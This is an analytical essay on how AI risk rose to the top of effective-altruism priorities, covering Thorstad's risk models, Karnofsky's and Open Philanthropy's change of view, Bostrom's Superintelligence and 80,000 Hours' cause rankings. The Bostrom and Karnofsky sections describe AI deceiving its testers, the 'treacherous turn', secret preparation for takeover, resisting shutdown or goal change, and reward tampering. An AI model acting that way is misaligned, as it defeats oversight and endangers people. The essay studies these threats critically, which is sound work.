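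The two halves of that advice conflict. The calculation treats $s$ as the same whenever superintelligence arrives, but people who hurry may make more mistakes. Ord's later estimates indicate how much extra risk would be tolerable. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, and a safe one would remove every other danger, the only risk left would be that it was unsafe. If people wait, they face all the risks together, which Ord puts at 1 in 6. Hurrying is therefore better only if the risk from a hurried superintelligence stays below 1 in 6. Ord already puts AI risk at 1 in 10, so the argument for speed fails if haste adds more than about seven percentage points. Even that limit favors hurrying, because it assumes that waiting would expose people to a full century of the other dangers.

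When speed and care conflict, Bostrom's argument about what is lost through delay favours care. The order in which technologies arrive is therefore a better argument for making superintelligence safe than for building it quickly. It also gives AI work an advantage over pandemic work, because a safe superintelligence might help with every other problem, whereas dealing with pandemics would still leave the problem of AI.

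### Does the danger ever end?

That help may matter a great deal, because escaping one danger is worth less if another will soon follow. The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection to longtermism on this point in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that people who think existential risk is very high should therefore value reducing it less, and he does so without disputing the total view or the use of expected value.

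He starts from a simple model that Ord had used. Each century of human existence has the same value $v$, each brings the same risk $r$ of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability $1-r$, the first two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

$$V = v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

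If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later centuries as they were. The future becomes worth $v[1-(1-f)r]/r$, and the gain is

$$\frac{v[1-(1-f)r]}{r}-\frac{v(1-r)}{r}=\frac{v f r}{r}=fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out because, when risk is high, cutting it by a given fraction is more likely to save the world, but the world will not last as long afterward. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century of human life. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century.

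In Thorstad's model, lowering existential risk by a fixed amount $a$ is worth $av/r$, where $v$ is the value of one century and $r$ is the risk per century. If $r$ is Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, the £10,000 gift that Greaves and colleagues valued at 10,000 lives would be worth about six, barely more than the best charities for people alive today would save with the same money.

Thorstad tries several ways to justify the larger estimates. He considers what happens if each century is more valuable than the last, and if a single project can reduce the risk in every future century. Neither is enough while risk stays at 20% per century. Cutting the risk in every century by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

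What does work is a *time of perils*, a period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries and the risk then falls to a much lower level $r_l$, the gain from the project becomes

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The left-hand part never exceeds $v$. The rest is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. For a project that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth, the gains in centuries of human life are:

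| Risk per century once safe | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short, and the safety that follows has to be close to complete. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces those odds every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

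Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are too weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but he sees no sign that this will happen fast enough. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they also develop new technologies, some of them dangerous. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence. Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but he leaves this argument aside as too large for the paper.

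This is Bostrom's argument about the order of technologies again, but more now depends on it. If none of the other routes leads to safety, the astronomical value of reducing *any* existential risk depends on AI. That alone does not put AI above pandemics, because preventing a pandemic before superintelligence arrives also helps humanity reach the safe period, and each percentage point of risk removed is worth the same under the formula. But AI work may also determine whether there is a safe period at all.

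### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad also presented the argument on the EA Forum, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where readers attacked his assumptions. One pointed out that even with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader found this absurd, because engineers routinely make complicated machines far more reliable than that and people will be trying hard to keep civilisation alive. The reader also thought that later centuries might be worth a billion times as much as this one, judging by how little of the Sun's energy people now use. Thorstad agreed that constant value was unrealistic. On constant risk, he replied that humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough, and that somebody needs to explain why it would.

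Another reader argued that it is not so strange to expect a time of perils. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, it could stay high or fall again, and the reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Others replied that if risk follows a steady trend, or changes rarely and suddenly, a high level will tend to persist. The reader conceded part of this but still thought it wrong to treat a return to safety as almost impossible.

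That concession helps longtermists, because they do not need to be sure that safety is coming. Even a 1% chance of the most favourable case in the table, counting nothing else, gives an expected gain of 1.6 centuries, sixteen times what the same project is worth under constant risk. At one chance in a million the advantage disappears, unless the safe future is far longer or richer than the table assumes. The dispute is then about whether anyone should act on probabilities that small.

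*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that AI does not belong in a model of constant risk. An asteroid might strike in any century, but humanity goes through the arrival of superintelligence only once. Either superintelligence is impossible, or people survive it, or they do not. This is a good reason to expect risk to fall after the transition, but not enough to restore astronomical estimates of the future's value. If AI risk vanished from Ord's estimates and nothing else changed, about 7% per century would remain, and the future would be worth only about twelve or thirteen centuries. The paper therefore adds that a benign superintelligence with no rivals might neutralise the other risks as well. It would have to stay benign and in charge for as long as there are people to protect.

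## How did the book Superintelligence win over sceptics and the largest funder?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007. For most of the next eight years he doubted that donors should fund work on it. By 2016 he was leading Open Philanthropy and making AI a major priority there. His change of mind mattered so much because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few individuals great influence over which causes it chose. He explained the change in a long personal account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016).

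### Tools, agents and silent experts

In a June 2010 post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. He felt unqualified to judge its arguments, so he looked at who else accepted them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that the experts had strong objections and had not bothered to write them down.

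By 2012 he thought he knew what the main objection was. In a long post on the forum LessWrong that year, Karnofsky distinguished between AI that works as a *tool* and AI that works as an *agent*. Google Maps is a tool. It scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. The two kinds of program start in the same way and differ in their last step:

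- A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure, then explains the result to a person.
- An agent calculates which action would score best on some measure, then carries it out.

Google Maps would not trick the driver, because it is not trying to make the driver go anywhere. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked like this and that people should expect the same of AGI. A very intelligent tool might even help researchers design a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory on the subject unnecessary. He complained that the institute's staff simply assumed AGI would be an agent.

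Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would not take the time to apply the institute's safety theory. This is a good argument against relying on the theory, but in making it Karnofsky conceded that somebody might build a dangerous agent.

Karnofsky had two other objections to the theory. He thought a superintelligence built by the institute would be more than 90% likely to cause disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was Friendly, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, because AI would develop in unforeseen ways.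 He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Both objections count against the institute's remedy at least as much as against its warning, and the first suggests that superintelligence is more dangerous than the institute claimed.

The rest of the post was about the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky wrote that it had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test its abilities. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff leads to an absurd choice, and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument too.

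Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and took it well. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky called existential risk a fairly promising area for donors and planned to investigate it further.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years later. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he gave two of his aims. He wanted people to take seriously the existential risk that success in AI research might bring, and he wanted to make enough progress on the problem for others to see what they could work on.

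*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) opens with the history of economic growth. It cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in size among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, but it shows that a change that seems absurd in one era can be ordinary in the next.

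Bostrom is wary of predicting when such a change might come. Since the 1940s, people have often expected human-level AI in about 20 years. He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it is soon enough to attract attention but leaves time for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. It may also be close to the length of the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. He does expect that AI will not stay at the human level for long after reaching it.

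His argument that this would be dangerous starts with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is a general version of the objection he had made to Yudkowsky in 1998. On this view, a superintelligence might have good goals, but its intelligence would not guarantee them.

Bostrom's next argument was the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some things are useful for achieving nearly any goal. An AI trying to prove a theorem and one trying to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off or gave them a different goal. In 2003 Bostrom had described a paperclip maximiser that behaved this way, and he now argued that most goals would lead to the same behaviour. An AI with no hostility towards people could still endanger them, because it could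 find other uses for their atoms and the resources they need.

An AI with a reason to take those resources would also need the power to do so. Bostrom thinks AI could go from human-level to superintelligent so fast that the first system to do it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists the abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI good at one of these could use it to acquire others. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and gradually takes over that work. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the people who could resist.

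This is the most doubtful step. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans control of the planet, but Davis replies that a much larger growth in brains, before humans appeared, had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. The step also depends on how fast AI improves. If several AI systems improved gradually and at about the same pace, none might ever be able to overpower the rest.

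Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a closed environment before releasing it would not show that it is safe. A dangerous AI would have as much reason as a safe one to behave well during the test, because behaving well would get it released. Once it was strong enough, it would stop pretending, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

A simple calculation shows how much this would weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose the testers start out thinking that an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Safe AIs always pass, and dangerous ones pass with probability $q$. After a pass, the probability that the AI is dangerous is

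$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q+0.5}=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

If only one dangerous AI in ten passes, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 9%. If they all pass, a pass is no evidence of safety and the probability stays at 50%. Bostrom argues that $q$, the probability that a dangerous AI passes, approaches 1 as AI gets better at planning.

If good behaviour by a sufficiently clever AI is never evidence that it is safe, no amount of good behaviour can show that Bostrom was wrong to worry about such an AI. But his argument applies only to an AI that can recognise a test and plan beyond it, so testers could still learn something from weaker systems.

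Bostrom wants people to know how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, because they could not rely on tests beforehand or correct a mistake after the AI had gained a decisive advantage. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of the book, summarises his conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. That is a reason to prepare, but it does not establish how probable the catastrophe is.

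### What the far future adds to the book

Bostrom also estimates how much humanity could lose. He uses the term *cosmic endowment* for all the matter and energy that people or their descendants might eventually be able to use if they settled space. *Superintelligence 8* gives his estimate as at least $10^{85}$ computer operations, or enough for $10^{58}$ human lives lived by minds running on computers. The two figures imply that each life takes

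$$\frac{10^{85}\ \text{operations}}{10^{58}\ \text{lives}} = 10^{27}\ \text{operations per life}$$

His 2003 paper on the cost of delay implies a similar figure, about $3 \times 10^{26}$ for a life of a century.

In the book's argument, the endowment gives an AI with an open-ended goal a reason to expand far beyond the Earth, and makes the loss to humanity vastly greater than the deaths of everyone now alive. The book's closing lines, which *Superintelligence review* quotes, describe reducing existential risk and using this endowment well as "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular point of view.

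Yet none of the steps leading to the danger depends on the endowment. An AI that sought only the Earth's resources could still kill everyone. Readers who gave no weight to people who might never be born could accept the whole warning and disagree only about how much priority it should have over other problems. This allowed *Superintelligence* to persuade people who were not longtermists.

### An old argument meets a new audience

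Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought Bostrom was making the institute's old case more clearly and carefully. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) took a similar view in a review article named after the book, also called *Superintelligence*. In a section headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky", he wrote that Yudkowsky had already expressed every one of the book's big ideas. Yudkowsky may have done so by 2014, but he did not have all of them first, since Bostrom made the 1998 objection.

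Goertzel thought Bostrom's main contribution was to present the ideas with the rigour of a good analytic philosopher. He wrote that Yudkowsky appealed to young enthusiasts who wanted to feel part of an exclusive club, whereas Bostrom wrote for sober adults who would normally dismiss anything that sounded like science fiction. But Goertzel complained that people often treated arguments that disaster was possible as if they showed it was likely. He also thought the dangers came from building AI as a system that maximises a reward, and did not apply to AI in general. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself, so he had a stake in the answer, but his second criticism is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

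Because the message was so familiar, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. He was greatly surprised when they did neither, and their reaction did the most to change his mind.

He had already begun to doubt his theory about the silent experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and learned that many of their colleagues had no particular argument against the risks. They had little interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. In January 2014 his staff began a brief investigation. By June his best guess was that nobody was acting, even though action might well be useful.

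The response to *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky much more evidence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Other experts criticised the book in an online discussion at Edge.org, but GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes their arguments as "largely unconvincing". Many of these critics discussed conscious machines with hostile feelings, whereas the machine Bostrom describes needs no feelings and does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal. Karnofsky noticed that no AI researcher used the argument he had made about tools. Friends in the field also told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. This was especially damaging to his old theory, because people are unlikely to have a good answer ready for an argument they have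 never heard.

The next evidence came from a conference on the future of AI, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015. Open Philanthropy paused its own investigation to see what would emerge. Afterwards, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he was impressed that nobody at the conference seemed to have the strong counterargument he had been expecting for years.

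GiveWell drew a more questionable lesson from the letter. If the signatories thought that losing control of AI was worth studying, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also a reason for concern. Either way, the letter strengthened GiveWell's case. Only a good rebuttal could have weakened it, and GiveWell had looked for one by writing to senior computer scientists and attending the conference.

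Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, about five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and FHI, which were about $1 million each. Karnofsky saw that the events that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, in which case AI risk was no longer neglected and he had arrived too late. He decided to help fund the same research programme, and his staff spent much of 2015 finding out who else was working in the field.

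He also had technical reasons for giving up his argument about tools. Researchers were making rapid progress with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. The networks were also very hard to understand from the inside, and a tool is much less reassuring if nobody can see how it reaches its recommendations.

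Karnofsky had good grounds for dropping his old assumption about the experts. But finding that experts have no answer to an argument only removes a reason for thinking it wrong, and does not show that it is right. He concluded that no academic field specialised in these risks and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He therefore depended more than before on the judgement of people who already believed in the danger.

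### The decision of May 2016

Open Philanthropy set out its case for making AI a priority in a series of posts in May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought that AI would probably qualify if it could do any one of three things:

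- do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that causes a change of that size
- do the jobs that employed most full-time workers in 2016, or earned most of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to hire people
- cause such a change directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons

None of these requires a superintelligence, so the case did not depend on AI suddenly surpassing human intelligence. An AI that excelled only at biology, for example, could be transformative.

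Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that it was at least 1%. A survey of leading researchers was consistent with this. When asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, they gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. But he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, so he relied more on three young researchers he knew well: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not reproduce and discussed how researchers might achieve each one. The list did not seem especially long, and several of the problems looked as if they might share a solution.

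Recent results supported the idea that a few general methods could achieve a lot. On a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning had also improved speech recognition and helped the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Taken together, the advisers' opinions suggested a probability of 10% or more.

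Karnofsky admitted that outsiders had little reason to be convinced. His advisers were close friends and not a representative sample, and he could not publish most of the conversations behind his estimate. He had also chosen the time span that Bostrom calls a sweet spot. He did so because he thought philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, so a change that might come within 20 years was urgent for a donor. He argued that the forecast differed from a Pascal's mugging because his investigation could have produced a lower number. He thought other dramatic advances, such as meat grown from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, had at most a 5% chance over the same period.

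Just over half of the 20 years has now passed, and AI has advanced faster than either group in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected. It has not yet changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, but the forecast of a 10% chance that it will do so by 2036 now looks cautious.

The rest of the case followed Open Philanthropy's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability (how solvable a problem is). On importance, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but said it might cause a global catastrophe if dictators or terrorists misused it or if its makers accidentally lost control of it. In his example of such an accident, a system that learns by earning rewards becomes capable enough to tamper with the sensor that records them. It might make the sensor always show the maximum, and then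 try to stop anyone from switching it off. It might pass every test and do this only once it was in use. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

Karnofsky considered the work highly neglected despite Musk's gift. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale. The few organisations that studied the risks also had little contact with the researchers building AI.

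Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and safety work on the methods of 2016 might be useless for whatever replaced them. He was reassured that the earlier AI arrived, the more likely it was to resemble existing systems, and that researchers had identified technical problems they could work on immediately. Even if their solutions proved irrelevant, the work would train people who could deal with the real problems later. The initial commitment was mainly senior staff's time.

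Karnofsky also sought out critics. His team asked to speak to 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers with a view broadly supported the plan. This is only modest evidence, because most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and several prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk.

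He was unusually frank about the dangers of his decision. He said that publicity about AI risk could lead to exaggerated news stories and then to premature regulation, and that the AI laboratories might do all the necessary safety work without donors' help. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", where his advisers and other effective altruists kept reinforcing his belief that the cause was important.

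The case depended very little on lives in the far future. When effective altruists first showed Karnofsky Bostrom's argument about astronomical stakes, he distrusted it as simple logic leading to a very strange conclusion. His friends said that such arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". In the 2016 posts he measured importance by how many people a problem affects and how deeply, and he focused on the next 20 years. He used expected value and mentioned that misuse of AI might have permanent effects, but he did not estimate the number of future people or claim that their interests outweighed those of people alive at the time. A 10% chance of something as big as the industrial revolution, with a real danger of catastrophe and hardly any donors, was enough to persuade him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he summed up the change as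 a move from sceptic to advocate.

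## How did AI reach the top of 80,000 Hours' career rankings?

Karnofsky based his 2016 decision largely on the advice of people he trusted. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first the same year and published its scoring system, so readers could see which guesses produced the ranking and substitute their own.

### From medicine to future generations

The organisation grew out of some figures on medical treatments. Around 2009 Toby Ord showed Todd data in which the best treatments produced about 15,000 times as much healthy life per dollar as the worst. Mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the same treatments stayed at the top after correction. Todd and his colleagues concluded that the choice of problem might matter more than anything else about a career.

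80,000 Hours then looked for even larger problems that attracted less help. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that factory farming was one. By Todd's figures, it kills around a trillion animals a year, while donors spend about $400 million a year on ending it. The work could also be cheap. One campaign spared roughly a billion hens from cages for about $85 million over ten years. Contact with the Future of Humanity Institute then led the group to consider future generations, who, like farmed animals, cannot vote or buy anything.

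The group had less to measure each time it changed priorities. Randomised trials show what a vaccine does, and animal welfare campaigners can count the hens they help, but Todd concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to see.

At first, 80,000 Hours ranked AI only as part of a broader category, global catastrophic risks. In *Which cause is most effective?*, an early list of eleven causes, staff scored each out of five for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Research into which causes do the most good came first, and promoting effective altruism came second with the same scores. Staff admitted that they might be biased towards these two, since they and their parent charity worked on both. Global catastrophic risks came third and global health sixth. That third category, which included AGI as one of several future technologies that might be dangerous, scored only two out of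 five for tractability because nobody knew which interventions would work.

By 2016 the group was looking for the next change as large as the industrial revolution, and Todd says AI seemed the most likely candidate. AlphaGo's success that year came much sooner than expected.

### How the scores work

The scoring system puts numbers on effective altruism's three tests. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, staff split the good done by an extra dollar into three parts that are easier to guess:

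$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}}\times\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Staff measure solvability as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the effort spent on it. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has one million, but adds only 1% to the budget of a field that has a hundred million.

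Problems differ so much that staff use logarithmic scores, in which two points represent a tenfold difference. A field that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. Since $\log(AB)=\log A+\log B$, adding the three scores is the same as multiplying the three quantities.

Scale is the only part of the score that depends on how much future people count. A problem scores 14 for scale if solving it would either cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point or save a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain.

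### AI against global health

Robert Wiblin published the scores for AI in an 80,000 Hours profile in about 2017. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years at 1% to 10%, which gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale. Spending of about $10 million a year gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. He thought doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk, which gave it 4 out of 8 for solvability.

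For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Global health* reports that easily preventable diseases in the poorest countries and India destroy 200 million to 500 million years of healthy life annually. That loss scores about 13 points for scale. Spending there is about $300 billion a year, above the $100 billion at which the neglectedness score reaches zero. The profile calls the problem highly tractable but doesn't give the percentage that doubling the effort would solve. If it is 10%, the problem scores 6 for solvability.

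| | AI | Global health | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 13 | 10 times |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 0 | 10,000 times |
| Solvability | 4 | 6 | one-tenth |
| Total | 27 | 19 | 10,000 times |

If doubling the effort would solve all of global health's problems, global health's total rises to 21 and AI's advantage falls to a factor of 1,000. EA Concepts reports a similar advantage, a factor of over 1,000, for the 2016 list.

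Most of AI's lead over global health comes from neglectedness, which doesn't depend on future generations. In reply to a critic, 80,000 Hours staff once calculated AI's scale score counting only people alive today. They assumed a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives within those people's lifetimes and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. This gives 75 million expected deaths, or one to two million a year, and a scale score of 12. AI's total score then drops to 24, still three to five points ahead of global health. Staff are reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more and consider three or fewer a close call.

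Even with future people included, the scores give them less weight than one might expect. Suppose each of those 75 million deaths costs 40 years of healthy life, and spread the loss over 50 years:

$$\frac{75\ \text{million deaths}\times 40\ \text{years}}{50}=60\ \text{million healthy years lost per year}$$

A 1% risk of extinction scores the same as a loss of one billion healthy years per year, about 17 times as much. Greaves and colleagues expect more than 10,000 future people for each person alive today. The ranking therefore counted only a small part of the astronomical stakes in the philosophers' arguments.

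The guess about solvability is much shakier. A scale score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3%, so removing a hundredth of that risk for $10 million would reduce it by 0.03 percentage points. Greaves and colleagues later supposed that £1 billion would buy a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, which is a thirtieth of the benefit for about a hundred times the money. At their rate, AI would lose about seven points and score roughly the same as global health. Their figure was also an assumption, made when the field was larger and the easiest work may already have been done. Even so, a different guess at this one unmeasured number could erase AI's lead over global health.

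Rachel Sadoff, then a Harvard student, criticized the scores on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. Sadoff complained, fairly, that the profile gave no source for its risk estimate of up to 10%, and argued that a speculative threat was outranking diseases that kill people every day. Sadoff also thought a 1% cut in the risk was too small to be worthwhile, but a 1% cut in a risk to everyone would be a bargain at $10 million. Whether $10 million would achieve that cut is harder to answer.

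### From scores to judgement

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published its next major profile of AI, Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Hilton (2022) put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, but said it could be as low as 0.5% or well over 50%. He estimated that the world had spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, and that about 300 people worked on them. Under the old scoring system, the higher risk would add a point for scale and the extra money would subtract slightly more than a point for neglectedness, so the two changes would roughly cancel out.

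Later profiles described the three factors in words, which made the order harder to check. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader compared the descriptions of nuclear security and factory farming. Both had a "large" impact, and factory farming was more neglected and at least as tractable, yet it ranked lower.

Part of the explanation is that 80,000 Hours had never ranked its list simply by adding up scores. Staff had always warned that the scores were rough and should be tempered by common sense. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes a passage saying that the organisation regularly surveys specialists and general advisers "who share our values", and puts one person in charge of gathering opinions and settling its position on the list. This process can include evidence that a formula misses, but it is also less likely to expose an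 error that all the advisers share.

### The bet of 2025

For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but still advised people about many other problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organization gave three main reasons for concentrating on AGI from April 2025: AGI might arrive within a decade, few people were working on its risks, and there was still time to influence it before governments and companies settled the laws and norms.

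The organisation kept its old articles online and still listed some jobs unrelated to AI, but set a higher bar for them. It expected to publish almost nothing new on subjects other than AI unless they affected how the arrival of AGI would go. It could still cover pandemics, because AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

Some readers regretted the loss of breadth. One argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years earning trust and a prominent place in search results, which smaller groups could not quickly replace. The reader wanted the AI work to have a separate name, so that people who cared about other problems would still have somewhere to go. Even someone who expects AGI soon should take seriously the reader's other argument, that if the next five years are dangerous, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whatever they believe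 about AI.

Staff answered that they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that their main decision was how to use their existing staff and site. They felt the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They agreed that nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said work on them could count under the new strategy. They conceded that they might lose some of their traditional audience, but thought a broader approach would miss other people they had never reached. These answers do not make up for the research they stopped doing, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that other areas will be more neglected as a result.

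If AI progress stalled, 80,000 Hours would also find it harder to persuade people next time, even about problems unrelated to AI, because it has reorganised itself around one forecast. The organisation describes its decision as a bet that might fail. It has already changed the forecast. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030", but it now refers to the next decade, because staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier. They give neither period a probability above one half.

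The strategy did not change with the date, but staff say they would reconsider it if they learned something important about the course of AI or about their own ability to help. They planned to identify warning signs, but they set a fairly high threshold for reversing the decision and named no date or result that would make them do so. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to tell whether the strategy has failed.

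### One entry becomes several

80,000 Hours divided AI into several problems in June 2025. The old entry had mainly concerned AI systems that pursue their own goals. A new one, near the top of the list, covered people who use AI to seize power, and others covered more speculative issues such as the moral status of digital minds. Staff also removed research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, the top two causes on the early list. They still valued both but found them hard to compare with the problems this work was meant to help solve.

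The rankings depend partly on how staff define each problem. Staff caution in their framework that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to outscore a broad one, as malaria outscores global health. Dividing AI into separate problems therefore let its most neglected parts rise in the rankings on their own. In the same update, staff merged nuclear weapons into the broader problem of conflict between great powers.

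The 2026 list from 80,000 Hours has seven core problems, in this order:

1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration
3. engineered pandemics
4. great power conflict
5. factory farming
6. global health
7. climate change

Todd describes the top three as nearly tied. Six "emerging priorities" come below the core problems, and at least four of them are also about AI.

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI. Todd estimates that around 1,000 people do research on alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems pursue the intended goals or to contain them if they do not. Only tens of people work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power.

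Under the old system, a problem with 1,000 people working on it would score 6 for neglectedness, and one with 10,000 would score 4. AI scored 8 in 2017. One more person working on AI now adds, proportionally, between a tenth and a hundredth as much as in 2017. Power concentration would still score about 9, which helps explain how a new and uncertain problem could go almost straight to the top of the rankings.

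The published estimates of AI's advantage have also shrunk. Todd now thinks that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as working on one of the best global health programmes, which he rates at 100 times a typical American social cause. Multiplied together, these imply a factor of 10,000. But the page that presents the list puts the top problems' advantage over familiar causes, such as education in rich countries, at 100 to 1,000 times. The two comparisons are not identical, but a difference this large suggests that the order of the list is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

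### Did the rankings change careers?

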